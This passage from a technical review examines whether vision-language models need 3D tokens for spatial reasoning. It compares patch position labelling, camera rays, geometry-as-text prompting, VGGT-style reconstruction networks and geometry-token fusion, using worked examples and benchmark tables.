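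Reconstructing 3D structure from ordinary images with networks such as VGGT can avoid both the shortage and the dependence on depth sensors. Fan and colleagues tested a version of this on a real robot, which they trained on a mixture of simulated and estimated point clouds. It succeeded in 57.5% of 120 trials with points from a depth camera and in 62.5% with points that a network, Depth Anything 3, estimated from ordinary pictures. The difference is only six trials, but the robot did not need the depth camera. Estimating the points slowed it to 1.7 decisions per second, compared with 3.0 for a similar model without points.

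Reconstructing point clouds from images makes more data usable, but it weakens the case that tokens must be three-dimensional. The estimated points add to the images only what the depth network learned in training. Because each point comes from a known pixel, a system could also skip the point cloud and attach the position to the image patch.

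## LLaVA-3D and Qwen-3D: image patches labelled with 3D positions

Several systems keep the content of each image patch and change only its position, from a row and column in a picture to a point in the room. They can use a pretrained image encoder without changes, which helps when 3D data is scarce. They also allow a cleaner test of Li's argument than most point-cloud models, because a team can train the same model with and without the 3D positions.

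### Placing a patch in the room

The system first needs a depth d for each pixel, from a sensor or a network that estimates it. It also needs the camera's pose and its intrinsics, which are the focal length and the pixel at the centre of the image. Zheng, Huang and Wang (2024), in *Video-3D LLM*, then use back-projection, the pinhole formula run in reverse:

p = R · (d · K⁻¹ · (j, i, 1)) + t

Here j and i are the pixel's column and row, and K is the matrix of intrinsics. R rotates the camera's axes to match the room's, t is the camera's position, and p is the resulting point in the room.

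Suppose a camera has a focal length of 500 pixels and takes pictures of 448 by 448 pixels, so the centre is at column 224 and row 224. It faces north and is 1.5 metres above the floor, 1 metre east and 0.5 metres north of a corner of the room. A patch on the back of a chair is at column 349 and row 274, with a depth of 4 metres. The patch is therefore (349 − 224) × 4/500 = 1 metre to the camera's right, (274 − 224) × 4/500 = 0.4 metres below it and 4 metres ahead. The camera's right is east, so the patch is at (2, 4.5, 1.1), in metres east, north and up from the corner of the room at floor level.

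A second picture, taken facing east from (0, 4, 1.5), shows the same spot at column 99 and row 324, with a depth of 2 metres. The spot is therefore 0.5 metres to the left of the camera, 0.4 metres below it and 2 metres ahead, which again gives (2, 4.5, 1.1).

A patch covers many pixels, so Zheng and colleagues average the pixels' 3D coordinates. This worked better than using the central pixel, but it can misplace patches at the edge of an object. If half a patch shows a chair 4 metres away and the other half shows a wall at 6 metres, the average position is in the air between them.

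The last step is to attach the position to the token. Video-3D LLM turns each coordinate into a series of sines and cosines and adds the result to the patch's vector. LLaVA-3D also adds a vector, but a small trained network computes it from the coordinates. Qwen-3D instead uses the rotary method, which depends only on differences between positions. Moving the origin of the room's coordinates therefore has no effect, but rotating the axes does.

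### The same models with and without positions

LLaVA-3D and Video-3D LLM both start from LLaVA-Video, a video model with ordinary patch tokens, and require depth, camera intrinsics and camera poses. SR-3D, introduced in *3D Aware Region Prompted Vision Language Model* (Cheng, Fu and colleagues, 2025), also lets the user mark an object in a single frame. It learns first from single images with depth estimated by a network, then from multi-view scenes with measured depth.

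The table shows each model's score without and then with 3D positions. In ScanRefer, the model must find the object that a sentence describes, and in Scan2Cap, it must describe a given object. Scan2Cap scores measure similarity to human captions and aren't percentages.

| Test | LLaVA-3D | Video-3D LLM | SR-3D |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScanQA, exact answers | 29.4 → 29.8 | 30.0 → 30.1 | not given |
| SQA3D, exact answers | 59.8 → 60.1 | not given | 59.5 → 62.2 |
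| ScanRefer, loose box match | not given | 57.5 → 58.1 | not given |
| MMScan question answering | 42.1 → 55.4 | not given | not given |
| Five VSI-Bench tasks | not given | not given | 52.9 → 62.0 |
| Scan2Cap | 29.7 → 84.1 | 31.0 → 83.8 | 94.3 → 97.9 |

The large gains on Scan2Cap are misleading because LLaVA-3D and Video-3D LLM use the coordinates of an object's centre to specify which object the model should describe. Without 3D positions on the patches, the model has no good way to tell which object that is. SR-3D can instead mark the object as a region in the frames, and 3D positions add only 3.6 points for that model. Some MMScan questions also depend on coordinates, which probably explains part of LLaVA-3D's gain there.

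Adding 3D positions made almost no difference to how LLaVA-3D or Video-3D LLM scored on ScanQA and SQA3D. These tests may be too easy to answer without geometry, since even models that can't see the scene do well on SQA3D. The base model mattered far more. LLaVA-3D scored 51.2% on SQA3D when built on a plain language model, 55.6% when built on one already trained with images, and 60.1% when built on LLaVA-Video, though these base models differ in other ways too.

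SR-3D provides the best evidence that positions help. It was tested with and without them on VSI-Bench tasks that cover distance, size and direction. Both versions had the same training, so both could learn the same shortcuts, and positions added 9.1 points. But when Cheng and colleagues skipped the training on single images, positions raised the score only from 51.1 to 51.2. The model apparently needed a lot of training before it could use them. LEO similarly made little use of its 3D tokens until a change in training.

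Geometry can also help select video frames before the model processes them as tokens. Video-3D LLM can choose frames that together cover as much of the room as possible. With eight frames chosen this way, it scored 53.5% on ScanRefer, compared with 48.9% for evenly spaced frames. With 32 frames, which cover most of a room anyway, the advantage nearly disappeared.

### Qwen-3D and rotary positions in the room

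*Qwen-3D* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2026) adapts Qwen2.5-VL to work in room coordinates. It back-projects the image features and averages those within the same 5-centimetre cube, which reduces a typical scene from about 33,000 vectors to 14,000. The language model then rotates queries and keys according to each token's place in the sequence and its x, y and z coordinates.

Lin and colleagues compared three position encodings on ScanRefer descriptions from 50 scenes. They counted an answer as correct if the volume shared by the predicted and true boxes was at least half of the boxes' combined volume.

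| Position encoding in the language model | Correct |
|---|---|
| 2D: row and column from one picture that shows the cube | 53.2% |
| 3D, with Qwen's original allocation of rotation rates | 49.9% |
| 3D, with the same range of rates on every axis | 53.5% |

The original allocation gives the fastest-rotating pairs of numbers to time and the slowest to the last axis, here z (height). All the points in a scene have the same time value, so the fast pairs can't tell them apart. The pairs for height barely rotate between the floor and a tabletop. Spreading the rates evenly fixes this. *SoPE* (2026) also argues that ordinary rotary positions lose 3D structure, and encodes distance, two angles and time.

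Lin and colleagues write that their encoding "significantly outperforms all other variants", but it beats the 2D version by only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance on 50 scenes. The 2D version also uses some 3D information, because it still merges features by their location in the room. The experiment shows that a poor 3D encoding can hurt performance, but gives little evidence that a good one is better than a 2D encoding.

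Other design choices mattered much more. Accuracy fell from 53.5% to 36.4% with the language model's usual causal mask, which imposes an arbitrary order on the points in a room. It fell to 39.7% when the language model had to pass its answer through a single token to the part that outlines objects. On the full ScanRefer test, the larger Qwen-3D model found 62.8% of objects by a looser standard, compared with 58.1% for Video-3D LLM. But it answered fewer ScanQA and SQA3D questions correctly, so it seems to be better at locating objects, not at reasoning about space in general.

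Replacing a trained model's position encoding may also disrupt what it has learned. *DK-VLM* (Su, Tian and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by keeping the original attention and adding a second attention calculation that uses geometry. For two patches at points x₁ and x₂, the second calculation uses the displacement x₂ − x₁, expressed relative to the direction the first patch's camera was facing. It also uses the movement between the two cameras. In each layer with both calculations, a learned weight sets how much each contributes.

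DK-VLM estimates all its geometry from ordinary images and scores 74.3% on VSI-Bench, higher than SenseNova-SI's 68.8%. But it was also trained on extra data about turns and headings, some of it derived from VSI-590K, the dataset used to train Cambrian-S. We therefore can't tell from the total score how much of the improvement came from the geometric attention.

### When the camera changes

A model without positions in the room has to judge distance from apparent size, which depends on the lens. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Capacities of MLLMs for Spatial Intelligence*, tested what happens when a model isn't given the camera's intrinsics. They trained a small Qwen2.5-VL to draw 3D boxes around objects in ScanNet images, then resized the test images.

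Resizing an image has the same effect on the formula as changing the focal length. If a chair 4 metres away appears at 0.8 times its usual size, a model that uses the original focal length will place it at 4/0.8 = 5 metres, and at 1.2 times its usual size, at 3.3 metres.

The Qwen model's score, which combines missed objects and false detections, fell from 45.7 to 24.3 on shrunken images and to 31.6 on enlarged ones. The score of VG-LLM, which adds features from the geometry network VGGT, fell almost as much, from 46.5 to 25.8 and 33.2. Training the Qwen model on six datasets from different cameras didn't solve the problem either, and its score on normal ScanNet images fell to 35.4.

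The proposed remedy gives each patch the direction of its line of sight, or camera ray, as well as the focal length. The ray's horizontal part is (u − c)/f, where u is the patch's column, c is the central column and f is the focal length. For the chair at column 349 in the first picture, this is 125/500 = 0.25. If the picture shrinks to 0.8 times its size, it is still 100/400 = 0.25. Unlike a position in the room, a ray doesn't include depth.

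As part of the remedy, the team also resizes and shifts images during training, updating the intrinsics to match, and adds features from UniDepth v2, a network that estimates depth in metres. The table shows scores on images enlarged by a factor of 1.2. This test covers fewer kinds of object than the first, so its scores aren't comparable with those above.

| Additions to VG-LLM | Score |
|---|---|
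| None | 39.1 |
| Camera rays | 41.2 |
| Resized and shifted training images | 42.0 |
| Depth features | 43.1 |
| Camera rays and depth features | 44.3 |
| All three | 52.1 |

The full remedy gains 13 points, but camera rays alone gain only 2. As with SR-3D's positions, the model seems to need training that makes the new information useful. If every training picture has the same focal length, the model can get the answers right while ignoring it.

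Zhang and colleagues call awareness of the camera a "prerequisite" for robust spatial intelligence. This supports the claim that a model must get 3D information somewhere, but their own system weakens the case for the word "prerequisite", because it uses UniDepth to estimate the camera's intrinsics from the pixels when an image comes without them. A patch model that was trained well enough might learn to do the same. Adding camera information also didn't help on every test. On VSI-Bench, their model scored 46.8%, below VG-LLM's 47.3%.

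### Object geometry as text

Another approach leaves the vision-language model unchanged and describes the geometry in text. Yuan, Kumar and Wang (2026), in *Boosting MLLM Spatial Reasoning with Geometrically Referenced 3D Scene Representations*, did this with GPT-5. Their system, GR3D, reconstructs the room from ordinary frames with a network called π³, groups the points into objects and fits a simple shape, usually a box, to each one. It writes a number on each object in the images and lists the numbered objects' positions and sizes in the prompt. The list leaves out the objects' names, so GPT-5 has to recognise the objects in the images.

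In one example, GPT-5 was asked whether a coffee machine would be on the left or right of someone sitting in a red chair and facing the bed. From the images alone, it wrongly answered left. With GR3D, it placed the chair at (290, −325), the bed at (65, −285) and the machine at about (40, −45), in centimetres. From the chair, the bed is in direction (−225, 40) and the machine is in direction (−250, 280). The cross product of these directions is (−225 × 280) − (40 × −250) = −53,000, and a negative result means the machine is on the right.

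| Test | GPT-5 | GPT-5 with GR3D |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench, all tasks | 50.3% | 59.8% |
| Relative direction | 42.4% | 69.5% |
| Absolute distance | 28.8% | 48.2% |
| Counting | 39.7% | 52.2% |
| Object size | 68.9% | 62.5% |
| MindCube | 55.0% | 66.8% |

This is close to the experiment suggested for the three chairs, in which a patch-token model gets the missing geometry as text. With that text and the same image tokens, GPT-5 did far better on direction and distance, so much of its difficulty there evidently came from missing geometry. The counting result is weaker evidence because so many of the correct answers are 2. The room-size result is weaker still because the prompt gives the calculated floor area.

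The list of geometry helped GPT-5 only when numbers on the images linked it to the pictures. With the same list but no numbers, GPT-5 scored 50.3%, no better than with no geometry at all. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the numbers with each camera's intrinsics and pose, so that GPT-5 could calculate where each object appeared, the score fell to 48.8%. GPT-5 sometimes projected the positions correctly but often made mistakes, especially when a question required several projections. A position label on each patch avoids this problem because the system has already done the calculation.

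### Are these 3D tokens?

In Video-3D LLM and SR-3D, each token is still a 2D token because it represents a region of one image, although it is labelled with a 3D position. If a chair appears in ten frames, it produces at least ten tokens, and the model has to infer from their matching positions that they show one chair. Qwen-3D instead merges every view of a 5-centimetre cube into one token. That token represents a place in the room, so it is a 3D token even though its content came from image patches. *LLaVA-3D* describes a similar merging step, but the version built on LLaVA-Video skips it.

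Zheng and colleagues compared labelled patches with 3D tokens using the same base model. To make the 3D tokens, they averaged the patch features within each cell of a 3D grid, then gave the model 3,096 of the resulting tokens. The 3D tokens did worse than labelled patches on every test: 28.1% against 30.1% on ScanQA, 56.1% against 58.1% on ScanRefer, and 54.9 against 83.8 on Scan2Cap. Labelled patches had some advantage, because the base model had trained on video frames and sampling the 3D tokens may have discarded useful detail. The results still count against the claim that 3D tokens make learning easier, at least with this much data.

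SR-3D's gain from positions shows that depth and camera poses help, but not that they have to be attached to tokens, because the version without positions had neither. Testing whether they do would require a matched model that gets the same geometry in text or as a training target. GR3D shows that supplying geometry in text can work without any change to the image tokens, which is evidence against the claim that 3D tokens are necessary. SR-3D's position format may still be convenient for other models, and *Reinforcing Dual-Path Reasoning in Spatial Vision Language Models* (2026) reuses it.

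### Wrong depth and wrong poses

All these methods can attach a precise but wrong position to a patch. If the depth of the chair in the first picture is overestimated by 10%, back-projection puts it at (2.1, 4.9, 1.06), about 40 centimetres from its true position. If the camera's estimated direction is wrong by 5 degrees, the chair's computed position is off by about 36 centimetres, and the positions of everything else in the frame shift too. In Qwen-3D, an error of that size puts the two views of the chair about seven cubes apart, so the system won't merge them.

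Lin and colleagues added random errors to the depth maps and camera poses. Qwen-3D's accuracy at finding objects hardly changed with noisy depth and fell gradually with noisy poses. But random errors partly cancel out when a system averages many views, whereas drift in camera tracking can shift a long run of frames in the same direction. Holes in the reconstruction also caused Qwen-3D to outline only part of an object.

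When Cheng and colleagues replaced measured geometry with estimates from the CUT3R network, SR-3D's exact-answer score on ScanQA fell only from 30.4% to 30.2%. This is weak evidence of robustness, because removing positions barely affected Video-3D LLM on the same test. Questions about direction are a better test. When Yuan and colleagues used VGGT instead of π³ for reconstruction, GPT-5's score on relative direction fell from 69.5% to 62.2%. VGGT doesn't estimate size in metres, so they had to set the scale from the typical heights of ceilings, countertops and desks.

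Yuan and colleagues traced a large share of GR3D's remaining errors to bad geometry. In cluttered rooms the system had trouble separating neighbouring objects, which led to wrong counts and sizes. Noisy points also made some boxes too large. These errors may explain why GPT-5 did worse on object size with GR3D than without it, since general knowledge of how big a sofa is can be more accurate than a poor measurement.

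Qwen-3D can make mistakes when something moves, even if the depth and camera poses are perfect. Lin and colleagues assume a mostly static room. If someone pushes the chair across the room during the video, the tokens' positions don't show which of its two locations is current.

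## VGGT: recovering 3D structure from ordinary patches

GPT-5 answered questions about direction and distance much better once GR3D had computed the room's geometry, but the network GR3D used for this took only ordinary pictures as input. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Oxford and Meta introduced an influential network of this kind, the Visual Geometry Grounded Transformer, in *VGGT*. It reconstructs a scene in 3D from flat patch tokens, without being given depth maps or camera poses, which makes it the strongest counterexample to the claim that 3D tokens are necessary.

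### From patches to a reconstruction

VGGT first runs each picture through DINOv2, an image encoder pretrained on ordinary pictures. DINOv2 uses 14-pixel patches, so a 448 by 448 picture becomes 1,024 patch tokens. VGGT then adds one camera token, which it later uses to work out the camera's pose, and four register tokens, where the network can gather information about the whole picture. These five tokens start as learned vectors that contain no information about the scene.

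The first picture gets its own version of the extra tokens, because VGGT expresses the whole scene in the first camera's coordinates. The network gets no frame numbers, so the order of the other pictures makes no difference. This fits Johnson's description of transformers as models of sets.

The tokens then pass through 24 pairs of attention layers. In the first layer of each pair, a token can use information only from tokens in its own frame. In the second, it can use information from tokens in every frame, so a patch showing a chair can be matched with a patch showing the same chair in another frame. For 32 frames of 1,029 tokens each, the first layer covers about 34 million token pairs and the second about 1.08 billion.

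Several small output networks, or heads, turn the results into geometry. The camera head uses the camera tokens to predict nine numbers per picture: four for the camera's rotation, three for its position and two for its field of view. Other heads use the patch tokens to predict each pixel's depth, its 3D position in the first camera's coordinates, and a set of features. A tracking module compares these features to find a chosen point in the other pictures. VGGT discards the register tokens at the end.

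The reconstruction has no metric scale. For training, the team divided each scene's true coordinates by the average distance of its points from the first camera. If the four sightings in the example of three chairs were the only points in the scene, that average would be 4.34 metres, and a perfect prediction would put the chairs at −0.23 and 0.23 in the first frame, and at 0.23 and 0.69 in the second. The two sightings at 0.23 still coincide, so counting the chairs doesn't require metres.

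Wang and colleagues trained the network, which has about 1.2 billion parameters, on 17 datasets with 3D annotations from depth sensors, simulators and older reconstruction software. Training took nine days on 64 GPUs.

### Accuracy and speed

The older way to reconstruct a scene is to match distinctive spots between pictures and calculate the camera parameters and the spots' 3D positions from the matches. Bundle adjustment then repeatedly adjusts all the cameras and 3D points until the points project to where the spots appear in the pictures. COLMAP is the standard program for this, and VGGSfM follows the same method with learned components.

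The table shows how accurately each method recovered camera poses. For each pair of pictures, the estimated rotation and direction of movement between the cameras are compared with the true ones. The score is the share of pairs within an error limit, averaged over all limits up to the stated angle. VGGT was not trained on RealEstate10K, which consists of videos of homes. COLMAP used different matching methods in the two tests.

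| Method | RealEstate10K, up to 30° | Tourist photos, up to 10° | Tourist photos, up to 3° | Time per scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLMAP | 45.2 | 44.8 | 23.6 | over 10 s |
| VGGSfM v2 | 78.9 | 76.8 | 59.3 | about 10 s |
| VGGT | 85.3 | 71.3 | 39.2 | 0.2 s |
| VGGT with bundle adjustment | 93.5 | 84.9 | 66.4 | 1.8 s |

Without any optimisation, VGGT was the most accurate method on the home videos and about 50 times faster than VGGSfM. On the tourist photos, VGGT scored 20 points below VGGSfM at the strictest limit and pulled ahead only after bundle adjustment. The network evidently gets close to the right answer by itself, but explicit geometry still adds precision. The home-video test used only ten pictures per scene, a disadvantage for COLMAP, which depends on finding many matches.

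Reconstruction gets slower and needs more memory as images are added. VGGT's main network takes 0.14 seconds to process 10 images, but 8.75 seconds and about 41 gigabytes of memory to process 200. Later versions are faster. *VGG-T³* (2026) reports an 11.6-fold speed-up on 1,000 images, with some loss of accuracy compared with full attention, and *BlazeVGGT* (2026) reports a 13-fold speed-up on 2,000 frames without retraining.

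### Which parts matter

Wang and colleagues retrained VGGT with parts changed or removed and measured the error in its 3D points on ETH3D, a set of indoor and outdoor scenes:

| Version | Error |
|---|---|
| Full VGGT | 0.709 |
| Every attention layer covers all pictures | 0.827 |
| Attention across pictures uses only the other pictures' tokens | 1.061 |
| No training on depth | 0.727 |
| No training on tracks | 0.790 |
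| No training on camera poses | 0.834 |

Alternating attention helps, but it only tells the model which patches belong to the same picture and includes no assumptions about depth or space. Training on camera poses helps about as much, although the 3D points already determine the poses. This redundancy is also useful at the output, where calculating the points from the predicted depths and cameras, instead of predicting them directly, reduced the error from 0.709 to 0.677.

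None of these versions uses 3D tokens or gives patches 3D positions, so the ablations can't show whether VGGT would have learned faster with either.

### What the network learns inside

A network could do well on these tests by memorising what rooms usually look like. Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) looked for geometry inside VGGT in *On Geometric Understanding and Learned Priors in Feed-forward 3D Reconstruction Models*. Each spot in a picture lies on a ray from the camera that took it. A second camera sees that ray as a line, so the same spot must be on that line in the second picture. This constraint is written x₂ᵀFx₁ = 0, where x₁ and x₂ are the spot's positions in the two pictures and F is a 3 by 3 matrix that depends on the cameras.

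The team trained small networks to predict F from the camera tokens at each layer. The predictions improved sharply around layers 12 to 14. Starting slightly earlier, in layers 10 to 16, some attention heads (parts of the attention mechanism) became good at linking patches that show the same physical point. Disabling four of these heads in one layer badly damaged VGGT's camera estimates, while disabling heads in randomly chosen early or late layers had little effect.

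VGGT is trained to predict the camera parameters that determine F, so it isn't surprising that F can be recovered near the end of the network. The experiment with disabled heads is better evidence that VGGT works by matching points across views.

VGGT also has the chair problem. Early layers often match a chair leg to a similar leg on the wrong chair, and only later layers find the right one. Bratulić and colleagues also arranged identical objects in a circle. VGGT could still recover the camera poses when uneven lighting broke the symmetry, but it failed when everything was symmetrical, as any method must. When they covered part of an object in one picture, about half of the attention heads that had matched the hidden patches still did. The network was inferring the hidden parts, which is useful when the inference is right but can also produce structure that doesn't exist.

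### Later systems build in even less

*Depth Anything 3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) replaces VGGT's special architecture with a standard pretrained vision transformer, changed only by rearranging its tokens so that some of the later layers can compare pictures. The network predicts a depth D and a ray for every pixel. The ray starts at the camera's position t and has direction d, so the pixel's 3D point is t + D·d. For the chair seen from (1, 0.5, 1.5) at a depth of 4 metres, the direction is (0.25, 1, −0.1), which again gives (2, 4.5, 1.1). Zhang and colleagues gave their model rays as input, whereas this network predicts them from the pictures.

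Accuracy depended heavily on what the model was trained to predict. On ScanNet++, a set of indoor scans, a smaller test version scored 35.5 for camera accuracy within 3 degrees when it predicted depth and rays, and 13.3 when it predicted depth and camera parameters directly. The plain transformer also beat a VGGT-style design of similar size by 30.3 to 2.0. Lin and colleagues attribute this to pretraining, because two thirds of the layers in the VGGT-style design had no pretrained weights. Pretraining on 2D images apparently helped more than a specialised architecture did.

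*VGGT-Ω* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), from largely the same group, scaled VGGT up. It kept patch tokens but dropped the heads for 3D points and tracks, leaving only those for depth and cameras. In a quarter of the layers that compare pictures, only the registers, now 16 per picture, can exchange information. For 32 pictures, that is 512 tokens instead of more than 30,000. Applying this limit to all of those layers lowered accuracy to about the level of the original VGGT, but processing 1,000 pictures took 11.7 seconds instead of 240.

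This table gives camera accuracy within 3 degrees on ETH3D and on Sintel, an animated film with a lot of movement. MegaSaM is an optimisation-based system designed for moving scenes.

| System | ETH3D | Sintel |
|---|---|---|
| MegaSaM | 5.9 | 22.5 |
| VGGT | 18.8 | 15.0 |
| Depth Anything 3 | 46.1 | 16.2 |
| VGGT-Ω, 1 billion parameters | 51.5 | 35.5 |
| VGGT-Ω, 10 billion parameters | 56.3 | 40.0 |

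VGGT-Ω's error in 3D points fell from 0.275 to 0.073 as the number of training sequences rose from about 2,000 to 2 million, or by roughly a third for each tenfold increase. Larger models also did better. If 3D tokens were necessary, the error should level off. It may still do so at a larger scale, but these results show no sign of it.

The networks improved as their designers built in less and trained on more, which seems to support Sutton's bitter lesson, but much of the geometry moved from the architecture into the training data. To label ordinary videos, the team matched points and ran COLMAP's bundle adjustment, then rejected most of the results. About 40 million videos yielded 0.8 million labelled sequences. VGGT-Ω is also trained to make two patch tokens more similar if they show the same place in the scene and less similar if they don't. The network therefore learns to link the two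 sightings of the middle chair without being given room coordinates.

Some models can also take geometry as an optional input. Depth Anything 3 accepts known camera poses, which improved its reconstructions on most datasets in a matched comparison but lowered its score on 7Scenes from 58.4 to 46.0. Wang and colleagues found that supplying extra geometry during VGGT-Ω's main training was often harmful, although early tests suggested that it helped during later fine-tuning. *Deep Prior Learning for Embodied Perception* (2026) describes VPGGT, a later system that accepts both camera poses and depth. In matched training, its changes improved camera accuracy when it received poses for all the pictures, even if those poses contained errors. When it received poses for only some pictures, it didn't reliably preserve them.

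### The mental-rotation test

VGGT has also done better than a leading language model on a task that looks more like spatial thinking. Hayashi and Hirata (2026), in *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models*, used 40 puzzles from SpatialViz. In each puzzle, the solver sees an object made of cubes and three alternatives, and must pick the alternative that can't be a rotated view of the object. People get about 79% right. GPT-5.2 got 50% right by itself, and between 50% and 62.5% with a tool that rotated 3D models of the objects on commands such as "left:30" and returned a picture of the new view.

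When the tool could also reset every object to a standard view, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose to between 85% and 97.5%, so the difficulty wasn't in recognising matching objects once they were lined up.

Hayashi and Hirata then tested the rotation step alone. Two of the three alternatives in each puzzle match the original, which gave them 80 pairs of pictures of the same object. VGGT received both pictures and predicted the rotation between them in a single step. GPT-5.2 had up to 12 attempts to turn one object with the tool until it matched the other. To check VGGT's answers, Hayashi and Hirata applied the predicted rotation to the 3D model and judged by eye whether the views matched. VGGT succeeded on 41 of the 80 pairs (51.25%) and GPT-5.2 on 14 (17.5%).

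They conclude that the transformer is "not inherently a bottleneck for learning geometric extraction", because VGGT is a transformer too. They suspect general models do badly because they aren't trained to recover camera poses.

The two conditions aren't strictly comparable. VGGT only had to estimate a rotation, while GPT-5.2 had to choose commands, interpret the resulting pictures and decide when to stop, and could have failed at any of these steps. But unlike VGGT, GPT-5.2 could correct its mistakes. The models also differ in size, training and purpose, so the 34-point gap doesn't measure the effect of any one difference.

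A smaller experiment tested both models on more similar tasks. GPT-5.2 was shown two pictures of an object turned by 15 degrees and named the direction correctly in one case out of six. When the object turned down, it answered "up" because the top was visible. VGGT correctly estimated left and right turns at every 30-degree step of a full circle. However, six cases are very few, and judging the results by eye may have been too lenient. In one example that the researchers count as a success, VGGT estimated 18.2 degrees for a rotation they give as 30 degrees.

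One transformer that recovers many rotations from patches is enough to show that the architecture permits it, so this conclusion doesn't depend on the comparison with GPT-5.2. It is less certain that training explains GPT-5.2's failures, because nobody retrained GPT-5.2 to predict camera poses.

VGGT failed when the object tipped forwards or backwards by more than 90 degrees, and on most sideways tilts of more than 30 degrees, probably because its training pictures were mostly upright. VGGT-Ω's training on unlabelled video includes random quarter turns, which might help, but Hayashi and Hirata tested only the original VGGT.

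### How a defender of 3D tokens could reply

VGGT learned from depth maps, camera poses and 3D points. These labels are training targets, not inputs, so they don't show that the input tokens must be three-dimensional. But they are a good reason to think that 3D information is needed somewhere, as a defender of Li's position could point out. The VGGT-Ω team expected that a network could learn reconstruction from unlabelled video alone, and tried several methods, including predicting new views. Only one helped, and it lowered the error just from 0.073 to 0.070. Even that method had to start from a network already trained on 3D labels.

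The defender could also say that VGGT makes 3D tokens internally. Its output is explicit geometry, and by the later layers its patch tokens contain information about depth and position. Other teams feed these features into language models, as Xun, Chen and colleagues (2026) do in *GT-VLM*. Li's phrase "3D-aware" could describe such tokens. On that reading, though, 2D patches are a good starting point, and the network can learn the 3D structure from them.

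The best reply is that recovering structure differs from reasoning about it. VGGT can estimate how an object turned, but it can't answer the SpatialViz question of which alternative is impossible, count the chairs, or work out which way to turn at the door. In the TRACE experiment, it could replace part of the describer but not the reader. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (Bonnen, Malik and Kanazawa, 2026) found that models trained on multiple views matched human accuracy on a test of 3D shape without special training for it. The models' responses also predicted people's errors and reaction times. The test involves more than measuring depth, but it is still a test of perception.

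VGGT therefore shows that a model can recover geometry from flat patches, without 3D tokens, when its training target is three-dimensional. It is still unknown whether flat patches are also enough for reasoning about space, or whether 3D tokens would have made VGGT's training more efficient. *VGGT-Ω* suggests that future general models could learn reconstruction alongside language with little change to their architecture, writing camera parameters as text and producing depth maps as images. Training a vision-language model this way could show whether learning to recover a room's geometry also makes a model better at answering questions about the room.

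## GeoSR and GT-VLM: geometry tokens beside image tokens

Vision-language models often get a room's geometry wrong when they answer questions about it. VGGT can recover the geometry but can't answer questions, so in 2025 and 2026 many teams tried to connect the two. Most run VGGT or a similar geometry encoder on the frames and feed its internal features to a vision-language model along with the usual image tokens. The encoder is usually frozen, so its weights don't change while the language model trains on questions about space.

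Like point clouds estimated from pictures, these features contain no new measurements. Most geometry tokens also represent a patch of one image, so they aren't strictly 3D tokens. Adding them mainly tests whether a vision-language model does better when another network has already estimated the geometry. This test requires a matched control model trained on the same questions without the geometry encoder.

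### Adding features or adding tokens

The simplest way to combine the two sources is to add them:

F = V + MLP(reshape(G))

V stands for the image tokens and G for the geometry features. Reshaping puts the geometry features on the same grid as the image tokens, and the MLP, a small network, converts them to vectors of the same length as the image tokens. A frame with 256 image tokens still takes 256 tokens, each now a mixture of image and geometry features.

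The alternative is to keep the sources apart and place one after the other:

F = [V; MLP(G)]

The language model can then attend to an image token and a geometry token separately, but the sequence gets longer. If each frame also had 256 geometry tokens, 32 frames would take 16,384 tokens instead of 8,192, with four times as many token pairs.

Most early systems used some form of merging. *Spatial-MLLM* (Wu, Liu and colleagues) uses a small network to merge VGGT's features with the image features of Qwen2.5-VL-3B. VG-LLM adds features from a late VGGT layer to the image tokens, as in the first formula. *SpatialStack* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) takes features from three depths of VGGT and adds them inside the first three layers of the language model. *GeoAlign* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) uses each image token to select two of 12 VGGT layers.

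All four methods have been through a comparison with a control that had the same training questions but no geometry. These are the VSI-Bench scores:

| Method | Without geometry | With geometry |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial-MLLM | 44.9% | 46.1% |
| VG-LLM's method, on Qwen3.5 | 64.8% | 66.4% |
| SpatialStack, on Qwen3.5 | 64.8% | 67.5% |
| GeoAlign | 66.8% | 71.4% |

The gains from geometry features are much smaller than the overall scores suggest. Spatial-MLLM's final score was 48.4%, nearly 18 points above its base model's, but 14.3 of those points came from training on the questions and only 1.2 from the geometry features. Reinforcement learning and a better choice of frames added the rest.

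Adding geometry sometimes lowered scores on other tests. SpatialStack and VG-LLM's method both lost about 4 points on the spatial questions in BLINK. On average across four benchmarks, SpatialStack beat its control by only 0.6 points, and VG-LLM's method was no better than the control.

GeoAlign's larger gain came mostly from two tasks that the 2024 models did especially poorly on. Its score rose from 49.6% to 59.8% on absolute distance and from 78.1% to 87.1% on relative direction, but by less than a point on counting.

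### GeoSR and the features that models ignore

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Make Geometry Matter for Spatial Reasoning*, found cases in which adding geometry features barely helped. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with and without these features. For static rooms, adding VGGT's features to the image tokens raised the VSI-Bench score only from 49.8% to 50.2%.

For moving scenes, the geometry features came from π³ and the method was more elaborate. It first combines 32 learned vectors with information from the question, then uses them to select relevant geometry. The resulting 32 tokens follow the image tokens. On DSR-Bench, which has 1,484 questions about videos with moving objects and cameras, adding these tokens lowered the score from 64.0% to 62.8%. The difference is about 18 questions, so another training run might reverse it, but the geometry clearly brought no large benefit.

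The team's explanation is that the model can get many training answers right from appearance alone. It can already use image tokens, so training does little to teach it what the unfamiliar features mean. LEO's training had a similar problem with point-cloud tokens.

The first of GeoSR's two remedies is to hide image tokens during training. With a probability of one half, GeoSR sets 80% of the image tokens to zero, so the model has to rely more on the geometry. It picks these tokens at random for still scenes, but for moving scenes it picks them from the places where the geometry seems most relevant to the question. After training, the model always gets the full image.

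The second remedy is a gate that controls the mixture:

F = α ⊙ V + (1 − α) ⊙ G

Here V and G are the image and geometry vectors after rescaling, and ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A small network computes α from both vectors, and each entry of α lies between 0 and 1. If α is 0.2 for some entry, the mixture there is 20% image and 80% geometry. The model can therefore rely on geometry in one part of the picture and on appearance in another.

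| Image tokens hidden in training | Geometry | VSI-Bench | DSR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 49.8% | 64.0% |
| No | Simple fusion | 50.2% | 62.8% |
| No | Gated | 50.9% | 64.9% |
| Yes | None | 49.6% | 58.1% |
| Yes | Simple fusion | 50.0% | 64.7% |
| Yes | Gated | 51.9% | 66.1% |

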